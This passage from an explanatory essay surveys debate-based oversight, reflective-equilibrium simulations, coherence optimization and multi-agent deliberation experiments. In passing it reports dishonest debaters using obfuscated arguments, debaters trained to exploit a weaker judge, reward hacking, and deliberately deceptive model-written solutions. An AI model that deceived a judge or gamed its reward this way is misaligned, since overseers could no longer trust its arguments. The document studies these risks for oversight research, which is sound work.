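Groups of three are therefore enough to beat ordinary voting in the model without chance, and groups of four are enough in the model with chance. In the earlier example, a group of three picks B if even one member supports it, because that member cares much more than the others. A wins only in the 13 percent of groups with no supporters of B.

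In both models, the distortion approaches 1, the best possible value, as the groups grow. Goel and colleagues still focus on very small groups because psychologists have found that people begin to conform in groups of around five.

The format of the discussion also matters. Suppose one option is a compromise at a distance of just over 1 from everybody, and every possible group of three also has its own project at a distance of 1 from its members and 3 from everyone else. If each group picks its favorite from all the options, it will unanimously pick its own project, and no group will propose the compromise. The winner will be nearly three times as far from people, on average, as the compromise. Groups of any fixed size can fail this way, which is why Goel and colleagues have groups compare particular pairs of options.

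These results depend on the group's choice reflecting how strongly its members feel, which requires a common scale for strength of feeling. The parliament of a person's possible selves also lacked such a scale. In a real group, the most confident speaker may not be the one who cares most. The models also keep every voter's position fixed, so a low distortion means that the winner suits people as they are now, not necessarily as they would be after reflection.

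### Debate before a judge who knows less

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, in which the debaters take turns making short statements to a human judge. The approach depends on their hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The set of possible arguments is enormous, but the debaters follow a single path through it. If both play well, the judge can learn the best answer from that path alone.

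To show how powerful debate could be, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only relatively easy questions. If one AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. If two systems debate optimally, the judge can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the winner of many board games under perfect play.

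Counting prime numbers shows how the method works. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven:

1. Alice must say how many are in each half. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false.
2. Bob challenges the second half. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges 13 to 16. Alice says there is one in 13–14 and one in 15–16.
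4. Bob challenges 15–16. Alice says that 15 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. The debate would take about 100 rounds for the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge may not need to read most of a debate. If a circuit with s logic gates can solve the problem, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This saves a great deal of human effort but makes each judgment more important, since a judge in the primes example who thought 15 was prime would have accepted the wrong total.

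### Flaws that neither side can find

Irving and colleagues' theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people and found that this assumption matters because a dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, one that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

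They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost certainly end in a small range that contains no factors.

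A judge may be unable to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one. In both cases the argument is long, every step that anyone checks seems fine, and one debater insists that there must be an error somewhere. One honest argument on a physics question had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. If an argument has 60 steps and the judge is 99 percent sure of each, independently, the chance that all of them are correct is 55 percent. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably spot the flaw in the RSA example, but they constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

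*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA case, Bob can say that either range might contain a factor. Alice doesn't know which one does, so she can't reliably show that he is wrong.

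Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is whatever most studies support, ρ is 4. If the conclusion depends on all of q subclaims being true, ρ is q, and Alice may lose even though she is right.

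The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on individual ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a good strategy for Bob exists, but their construction requires already knowing the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The bound on the strategy's size grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim, so ten more subclaims multiply it by more than a billion. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the original preprint's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

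*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor protocol that removes several of these limits. Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob picks one at random to examine, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and that the claim is true if most of the 99 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers must not really support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of those. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion. Bob can point this out, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers really do support her claim.

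Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every individual question. If the argument has d levels and sensitivity of at most ρ at each, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates would give a 95 percent chance of exposing it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judges only to answer questions.

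The new protocol covers the same stable arguments as the old one, so it does not solve the problem for arguments in which every step matters. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a similar restriction, although it replaces the two debaters with a single AI system that proves its answer to the judge. One of its methods works when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong.

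Stability is a reasonable requirement for evidence about a drug, but it would favor some moral views over others. Suppose Alice wants to show that a policy violates nobody's rights, and makes a separate claim about each of the 1,000 people it affects. One false claim would overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 1,000 and she would lose under any practical limit. An opponent would need to establish only one violation. An argument that the policy's benefits far outweigh its drawbacks could easily be stable. The protocols are therefore better suited to weighing benefits than to enforcing absolute prohibitions.

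### What the debate theorems require of the judge

In all of these debate theorems, the judge's answers to the simplest questions are correct by definition, and the rule for combining them must give the correct answer to the larger question. Both conditions are at least possible to test for a factual question, but for a question of value they require the judge's moral opinions to already be consistent with one another.

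In the example of the town that might close a bus route to pay for a clinic, a judge might believe both that saving several lives a year is worth inconveniencing a few hundred riders and that nobody should lose their only way of getting to work for someone else's benefit. The judge's answers support closing the route if Alice splits the question into total benefits and total costs, but support keeping it if she splits it into what each person could reasonably object to. Bob has no false statement to expose in either case, and the outcome depends on how Alice divides the question.

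Philosophers say a person is in *reflective equilibrium* when they have revised their principles and their judgments about cases in light of each other until the two fit together. A judge in reflective equilibrium would not have this problem. But reaching that state is much of what people hope deliberation will achieve, and the debate theorems assume the judge has already reached it.

Irving and colleagues also worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that the prior beliefs of AI judges played a significant role in debates on subjective questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for human judges. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy, but by Condorcet's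 theorem, this would make matters worse on any question where most judges share the same prejudice.

They also suggest asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not worked. This would detect instability, but a judge who never reconsidered a prejudice would pass. To test whether debate can correct mistaken moral sentiments, they propose measuring whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Researchers could do this only for biases they can already recognize.

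## Simulations in which the best equilibrium is known

The debate theorems assume a judge whose principles and judgments already fit together. A simulation can instead start with a simulated person whose opinions conflict and track how they revise them. The programmer has written a formula for how well a set of opinions fits together, so a computer can also find the set that scores best and check whether the simulated person reached it.

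### Revising principles and opinions in turn

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a model of this kind. A simulated person considers a fixed list of sentences, and a fixed set of arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The person's *commitments* are the sentences they currently accept, and their *theory* is a set of principles from the same list. The theory must be consistent, but the commitments may conflict as long as the person doesn't accept both a sentence and its direct negation.

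Three scores, each at most 1, measure how good the person's position is. With N sentences on the list:

- *Account* is 1 − (D/N)². D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no opinion.
- *Systematicity* is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. It rewards a few principles with many implications.
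- *Faithfulness* is 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of original commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

The total is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness, for which Beisbart and colleagues mainly used weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The person first picks the theory that gives the highest total with their current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest total with that theory. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything.

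The examples in the original work use seven abstract sentences, which could be about the town with the bus route:

1. The town should always do what helps the most people.
2. The town should never withdraw a service that someone depends on.
3. It should build the clinic in the busiest district.
4. It should close the bus route to pay for the clinic.
5. It should keep the fire station.
6. It should keep a ferry that has three regular passengers.
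7. It should keep the night shelter.

Suppose that, given the facts about the town, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. A resident starts out accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, even though 2 rules out 4.

The resident's best theory is sentence 1 alone. It contradicts one commitment and has two implications on which the resident has no opinion, so D is 1.6 and the total is 0.982. Sentence 2 alone would score 0.940. The resident then revises their commitments to match the theory by accepting 1, rejecting 6 and reversing their view of 2. This slightly lowers faithfulness but raises the total to 0.998, the highest score available from this starting point.

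The resident gave up sentence 2 because their other three opinions fitted sentence 1. The model counts every sentence equally, so the resident would have given up sentence 2 even if they cared more about it than about the other three combined. Beisbart and colleagues say strength of conviction would be easy to add, but they left it out to keep the model simple.

### How often the process finds the best position

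The process always stops, because every revision raises the total score and a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many positions. But the person may stop before reaching the best position. Suppose two theories, each with matching commitments, score 0.95 and 0.97, and combining either theory with the other's commitments scores 0.80. Someone who reaches the 0.95 position will stay there, because moving to the 0.97 position requires changing the theory and the commitments at the same time.

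Beisbart and colleagues measured how often runs end at the highest possible score. This happened in 95 percent of 500 runs with random starting commitments, and in 88 percent of another 500 runs with four chosen starting points and random weights. The highest-scoring position is not always a perfect fit, since the formula may favor a simpler theory that accounts for the commitments less well. About 71 percent of the first set of runs and 57 percent of the second reached the highest score with commitments that matched the theory exactly.

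In this model, a person who has stopped changing their mind has usually found the best position. But all 1,000 runs used the same seven sentences and arguments, so they don't show whether the success rate falls as the problem grows. That is hard to test because the number of possible positions grows so quickly. A person can accept, reject or have no opinion on each sentence, so seven sentences give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, which a computer can easily check against every theory. Twenty sentences give about 3.5 billion sets, and checking every pairing with a theory could take up to 12 billion billion comparisons. A real moral question can involve more than 20 sentences, and the best equilibrium would then be unknown.

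Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used a version in which the person changes only one sentence at a time. With 20 sentences, this leaves 40 alternatives at each step instead of billions. Lohse reports that a 2022 comparison by Flick found this version about as good as the original, but only where every argument has a single premise. Many moral arguments need at least two premises, a principle and a fact.

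All these success rates measure how well the process maximizes a formula that the modelers wrote. In the town example, moving 0.15 of the weight from account to faithfulness makes the resident's highest-scoring position one that adopts sentence 1 as the theory while still accepting sentence 2, which contradicts it. The process finds this position too, and that would count as a success.

Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. They mention choosing weights that produce the results supporters of reflective equilibrium expect, but simulations with those weights could hardly be independent evidence that the method works. Anyone who thinks a view is justified by following the right steps would not judge the outcome by its score, whatever the weights.

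### Whether different people end up in the same place

Three of the four starting points that Beisbart and colleagues worked through lead to sentence 1. In the fourth, the resident accepts sentences 3 to 7 and has no opinion on the two principles, sentences 1 and 2. Two theories tie for first place, one combining sentences 1 and 7 and the other combining sentences 2 and 3. The computer picks one at random. The resident later drops sentence 7 or 3 from the chosen theory and ends up fully committed to the principle that remains.

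Two residents with identical opinions, arguments and weights can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the bus route and the ferry, and both conclusions score 0.992. This is path dependence in a model where the best score is known, and the equal scores give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found much more divergence in a model where people meet cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case may differ from it and still be acceptable. Some cases also come with an intuition that they are acceptable or unacceptable.

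Suppose the question is when a town may close a service, and the four features are whether closure saves lives, whether users had warning, whether they have an alternative, and whether the town could reverse it. A person's central case is YYYN, and they tolerate one difference. They then consider NYYY, which differs in two features but seems acceptable. They could:

- move the central case to NYYN;
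- move it to YYYY;
- tolerate two differences instead of one;
- ignore the intuition, now or after postponing the case.

Either new central case would be a minimal change, but the two resulting rules each accept five cases and share only two. Tolerating two differences would mean accepting 11 of the 16 possible cases. All four responses are legitimate in the model, and each affects how the person handles later conflicts.

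Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten people working separately until each had a rule that agreed with how they had sorted every case. Unless the people had a lot in common, they ended up with close to ten different rules, which is hardly more agreement than chance would produce. With five features, there are 128 rules that neither accept nor reject everything, and ten people choosing among them at random would pick 9.7 different ones on average.

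Starting everyone with the same rule helped, but members diverged more when they had more intuitions, even if they all had the same ones, because each conflict gave them another chance to respond differently. Groups did best when their members also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, and agreed on which features mattered most, though some of these groups still split.

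Baumgaertner and Lassiter meant their model to make equilibrium easy to reach, so they expect real people working alone to do no better. I am less sure that one of their simplifications makes equilibrium easier to reach, because it prevents simulated people from reconsidering a case once they have accepted or rejected it.

That guarantees that each person finishes, but it also locks in early differences that real people might correct. The simulated people never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect they would converge much more if they did.

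People may not need to share a whole outlook if they can agree on what to do. John Rawls hoped citizens with different moral doctrines could each find reasons in their own doctrine to accept the same political principles of justice. Lohse tested this idea with four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. Each simulated citizen began with random everyday judgments and no opinion about the doctrines or the political conception. Lohse ran 70,000 simulations, varying the logical connections between the doctrines, the judgments and the political conception.

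On average, 34.7 percent of the citizens ultimately accepted the political conception. The figure was 33.5 percent when none of the four doctrines implied it and 74.5 percent when all four did. Even at 74.5 percent, the chance that all ten members of a group would accept it would be only about 5 percent if citizens' results were independent.

When no doctrine was connected to the political conception, no citizens accepted that conception. Lohse finds this worrying for Rawls's hope but explains that it follows from the simulation's design, because the citizens had no political judgments of their own and so no other reason to accept a political conception. Lohse suggests adding such judgments to see whether citizens would then accept the conception on its own merits.

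### Coherence in language models

A language model can sometimes become more accurate by making its answers to different questions fit together, without anyone telling it which are right. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this works. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

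where P is the probability that the original model gives each answer after seeing the earlier ones. To increase coherence, the model repeatedly picks a question and answers it again with its other current answers in view. This resembles the search for reflective equilibrium, but there is no separate theory, and the model's training takes the place of the modeler's three scores.

In one example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it, and divide evenly between mustard and other sauces for burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces for fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard and ketchup. Someone guessing a random person's habits would get 30 percent of the individual answers right by always saying mayonnaise, but 35 percent by saying mustard and ketchup. So even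 when the probabilities are exactly right, the most coherent set of answers can have more mistakes on average than another set.

The main theorem concerns a learner that is given the correct answers to N of the questions and searches for a set of answers that does well on those questions, with a penalty for incoherence. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on its accuracy that is highest when P is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that process.

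The method with the highest guaranteed minimum need not be the one that works best in practice. The guarantee is also weak, because it applies only when the permitted chance of failure is extremely small compared with the probability of the answers. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, the permitted chance might be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the guarantee would then provide no assurance without roughly 1,600 known answers. The claim that a model can optimize for coherence alone, with no separate term for known answers, is only a conjecture.

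Qiu and colleagues also show that a simple form of debate, in which each side keeps rewriting its argument in response to the other's, is a special case of their method. Over time, the debate favors pairs of arguments that are likely to occur together. This result doesn't show that the better-supported side wins, and this version of debate has no judge.

The method was tested on school mathematics problems, using a small language model with one billion parameters. Over 100 runs of 40 rounds each, the model's average accuracy on the problems it was revising rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. On separate problems, it rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. Averaging each run's best round gives 45.9 percent, but picking the best round requires knowing the right answers.

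In early trials, the model sometimes became stuck on a narrow set of answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect these answers were inaccurate despite being highly coherent. They stabilized the process by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original context instead of its latest one.

In another test, a very small model had to distinguish GPT-5's honest solutions to mathematics problems from solutions GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it considered each solution separately, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions supported one another.

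These results are encouraging for mathematics, where correct solutions have a lot in common and the training data contain many of them. For questions of value, correct answers would come from ideal reflection, and no model has trained on its results. Models have trained on human writing, where a common prejudice can fit very well with the arguments people usually give for it.

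## Experiments on questions with known answers

Qiu and colleagues could tell that coherence had improved their model's mathematics because the problems had known solutions. Other researchers have used such problems to measure how accuracy changes when people discuss a problem, AI systems argue before a judge, many helpers each work on a small part, or one model reasons for longer. More deliberation often helps, but some of the gains disappear after fairly small design changes.

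### People who talk before they answer

The average of many people's independent guesses is often more accurate than an expert's judgment, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Joaquín Navajas and colleagues tested whether the guesses improve if people talk first. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone answered alone, then agreed on an answer in a group of five, then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers.

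The groups deliberated separately, which probably matters a lot. In the earlier example, 101 voters all adopted the view of a speaker who was right 80 percent of the time, and the majority's accuracy fell from 98 to 80 percent. If the voters instead split into 21 small groups, each following its own equally accurate speaker, and the speakers err independently, a majority of the groups is right 99.9 percent of the time. Discussion makes each group more accurate, and pooling the groups' answers cancels many of the mistakes that discussion spreads within them.

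In 2026, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the procedure with people in an online chat room, using questions such as how many countries are in the Southern Hemisphere. Pooled consensus answers were again more accurate than those of large independent crowds.

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 144 students answered factual questions about subjects such as geography and crime, giving five estimates for each question. Some students could see other people's estimates between rounds. These students' estimates drew closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd as a whole did not become more accurate. An observer without the answers could have mistaken this herding for progress, since both agreement and stability increased.

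The students saw numbers without reasons. Someone who hears only "300 meters" can move toward it or ignore it, but someone who hears "about 100 floors at 3 meters each" can check the reasoning. The students also formed a single pool, so there were no separate groups whose errors could cancel.

### Three language models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, ran a similar procedure with three small language models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It had three stages:

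1. Each model answers alone and writes a short justification.
2. One model from each company joins a simulated chat room. They take turns writing messages of about seven words and try to reach consensus within ten rounds.
3. Each model reads the whole conversation and privately gives a new answer, which can be its original answer, the group's, or something else.

In the estimation task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a glass jar from each of 14 photographs. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. Errors were measured on a logarithmic scale and are given here as the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low. The average of a group's three initial estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's consensus by about 2.5. Individual models improved from a factor of about 3.0 before the discussion to 2.5 afterward. Even after this improvement,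 an error of that size would mean an estimate of 80 or 500 for a jar of 200 disks.

Some of the reported p-values are implausibly small, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸³, because they come from comparing thousands of random subsamples of the same answers. A comparison within each of 167 separate groups is better evidence, and it also favors discussion.

The peer-review task used 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, half of which had been chosen for oral presentation and half rejected. Consensus ratings predicted these decisions better than the average of each group's initial ratings, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The "right answers" are human reviewers' verdicts, and the 2021 experiment with two separate committees showed how noisy such verdicts are. On 82 of the 100 papers, the models' private ratings after the discussion exactly matched the agreed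 rating. The discussion may have persuaded them, or they may have copied the number.

In the forecasting task, the models predicted 44 outcomes of the 2026 soccer World Cup before they happened. Pooled consensus forecasts beat pooled independent forecasts on 31 of the 44, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues could not distinguish the consensus forecasts' accuracy from that of Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The models had much less information than the bettors, because their training data ended between May 2024 and July 2025, before the tournament draw, and they could not search for news. But even their independent forecasts were only slightly worse than the market's, and 44 events are too few to distinguish forecasters of similar accuracy.

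For the estimation and peer-review tasks, the researchers also formed groups from three copies of the same model. For all three models tested, the copies' consensus after discussion was no more accurate than the average of their initial answers.

Even the mixed groups often did worse than their best member. Google's model was more accurate by itself than the mixed groups at estimating disks and forecasting matches, and Anthropic's was more accurate by itself at peer review. Someone who knew which model was best at a task would have done better to ask it alone. But the best model changed from task to task, and the researchers could identify it only by scoring the answers, which nobody could do for a value question.

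### Why some model discussions gain nothing

Du and colleagues introduced *multi-agent debate*, in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Despite the name, there is no judge, and no model is assigned a side to defend. Du and colleagues found that the method improved reasoning and factual accuracy, and many others applied it to mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

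*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the benefit of collecting several answers from the benefit of letting the models communicate. A majority vote without communication accounts for most of these gains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, averaged 72.1 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks with a single answer and 76.9 percent with a majority vote. For another small model, voting raised the average from 62.0 to 72.4 percent. A researcher who compared a debate only with a single answer would credit the debate with an improvement that came mostly from asking several times.

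A simple model shows why talking might add nothing. Suppose five copies of a language model each favor the right answer with probability 0.6, and that each holds this belief as if it had seen ten earlier answers, six of them right. Each copy then sees one answer from all five and adds these to its tally. On average three of the five are right, so the expected new probability is

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6.

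The probability that a copy answers correctly is a martingale, so its expected value stays at 0.6 however many rounds of discussion follow. A rational participant's forecasts are also a martingale, but here the property means that discussion does not improve a copy's accuracy on average. A majority vote on the five initial answers is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round of discussion, a new vote is right only 67.5 percent of the time, because the copies have seen the same five answers and now tend to make the same mistakes.

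The calculation counts answers and leaves out any reasons given for them. Another theory, by Hu and colleagues, treats each response as evidence about the truth. Under that theory, debate can beat the initial vote if at least one model starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative and some further conditions hold. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the two theories as complementary. They make different assumptions, so both can be right about different groups. The martingale result relies on symmetry between the models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual setting for this result, where all the models have identical parameters and differ only in the random sampling of their text.

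Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiment helps separate the explanations. Copies of one model that exchanged messages did not improve, so giving reasons was not enough. Different models that saw only one another's estimates improved somewhat, but less than different models that talked. So both diversity and exchanging reasons seem to matter, at least for estimating disks.

The baselines also differ. The chat-room experiment compared consensus with an average, and one wild estimate can badly distort an average of three. If the true number is 200 and the estimates are 180, 210 and 600, the average is 330. A group that only ignored the 600 would do much better, but so would taking the middle estimate without any discussion. A majority vote on a multiple-choice question already ignores the odd answer out, so discussion has less to add.

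| Experiment | Participants | What they exchanged | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navajas and colleagues | People in separate groups of five | Spoken discussion | Average of independent answers | Discussion more accurate |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Students | Estimates only | The crowd's own earlier answers | More agreement, no gain in accuracy |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, mixed groups | Three different models | Reasons and short messages | Average of the group's initial answers | Discussion more accurate |
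| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, copies | Three copies of one model | Reasons and short messages | Average of the group's initial answers | No gain |
| *Debate or Vote* | Several copies of a small model | Answers from the previous round | Majority vote without discussion | Voting explains most of the gain |

Discussion can also suppress a correct minority. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites experiments by Wu and colleagues in which weak models corrected only 3.6 percent of biased stances during debates and tended to abandon correct judgments to join the majority. Researchers can count how often this happens when a question has a known answer, but on a value question they can't tell whether a dissenter who gave in was right.

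### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate, as Irving and colleagues define it, has a judge and assigned sides, and experiments on it have mostly tested whether it makes the judge more accurate. The best-known positive result is in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two debaters who had read a story argued over a question about it before a judge who had not read it. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent for judges who had neither the story nor a debate.

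Much of this gain may come from the debaters' access to the story, since they could quote passages the judge would not otherwise have seen. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested questions where the debaters had no hidden text, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is easy to meet when the debaters have read the story. It is unclear what would meet it on a question such as whether to close a bus route, where the debaters might know more about buses than the judge without being better at weighing the riders' losses.

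Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* than ordinary training on another model's feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

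The October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues are unusual in measuring what judges believed before the debate. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements for three turns of up to 100 words each. Each human judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. The five experiments included 507 people in total.

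With a single judge, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, the judge could question one AI system that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate can correct mistaken beliefs and that advice from a single expert does not.

The conclusion is plausible, but the starting points make the contrast look stronger than it is. The debate judges began below 50 percent, so they would have improved by almost nine points, more than half of the reported gain, if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. The consultancy judges began just above 50 percent and could not have gained this way. After the procedures, the two sets of judges were nine points apart. The five experiments averaged about 100 participants each, and a group of 100 people tossing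 coins would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's answers to related questions. For example, someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners had a real market in the 1970s should be less likely to think that a crash in 2000 involved a test flight. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit. But the p-value was 1.0, so the increase is not statistical evidence of transfer. Transfer matters for values because a deliberation is more useful if it improves someone's outlook and not just their answer to the question under discussion.

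Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop was not quite statistically significant. These judges answered most questions correctly without debates, so they had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix.

Panels of human judges who combined their verdicts through a weighted vote did best, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Panels of model judges did not gain significantly from voting or discussion, whatever their size. In panels of similar models, a judge who alone was right switched to a wrong answer more often than a judge who alone was wrong switched to the right one, even though the judge who was right tended to be more confident. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. This fits the chat-room experiment, where discussion helped only if the models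 were different, and it suggests that similar models may find the same wrong arguments persuasive.

### Splitting a question into parts

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested the idea behind amplification, which it called factored cognition, on people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

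Small error rates add up quickly. In the earlier example, 13 copies of Hugh worked on the bus route. If each copy is independently right 95 percent of the time, and the final answer is right only when all 13 copies are, then the final answer is right 51 percent of the time. Asking three copies each question and taking a majority vote would raise each step's accuracy to 99.3 percent and the final answer's to 91 percent. Voting corrects only random slips, not biases that all the copies share.

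Splitting works much better if the problem has a natural structure. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models never saw the correct answers to the full problems, only how to break each problem into slightly easier ones. They learned almost as efficiently as models trained on the correct answers. However, the researchers chose problems that they knew how to split correctly, and nobody has a similar rule for value questions such as weighing a clinic against a bus route.

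In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023), a language model wrote the subquestions itself and, in one version, answered each in a separate context without seeing the original question. Its accuracy sometimes approached that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and its stated reasons were a better guide to what had determined the answer. Someone who wants to audit a deliberation might accept a small loss of accuracy for that. Answering the subquestions separately also reduces the chance that the model will decide on a conclusion first and answer every subquestion to suit it.

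### One model that reasons for longer

Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming partly by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This extra computation is called *test-time compute* because it happens when the model answers instead of during training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which more computation of this kind makes the answers worse.

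On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The researchers therefore built new tasks to look for failures:

- *Counting with distractions.* A question mentions an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude models that reasoned for longer were more likely to work the probability into their answer. OpenAI's models resisted irrelevant details better but could be misled if a simple question resembled a famous puzzle.
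- *Prediction with misleading clues.* The model predicts students' grades from facts about their lives. At first it sensibly relies on how much they study, but with longer reasoning it gives more weight to less informative facts, such as how much they sleep. Seeing some solved examples largely corrected this.
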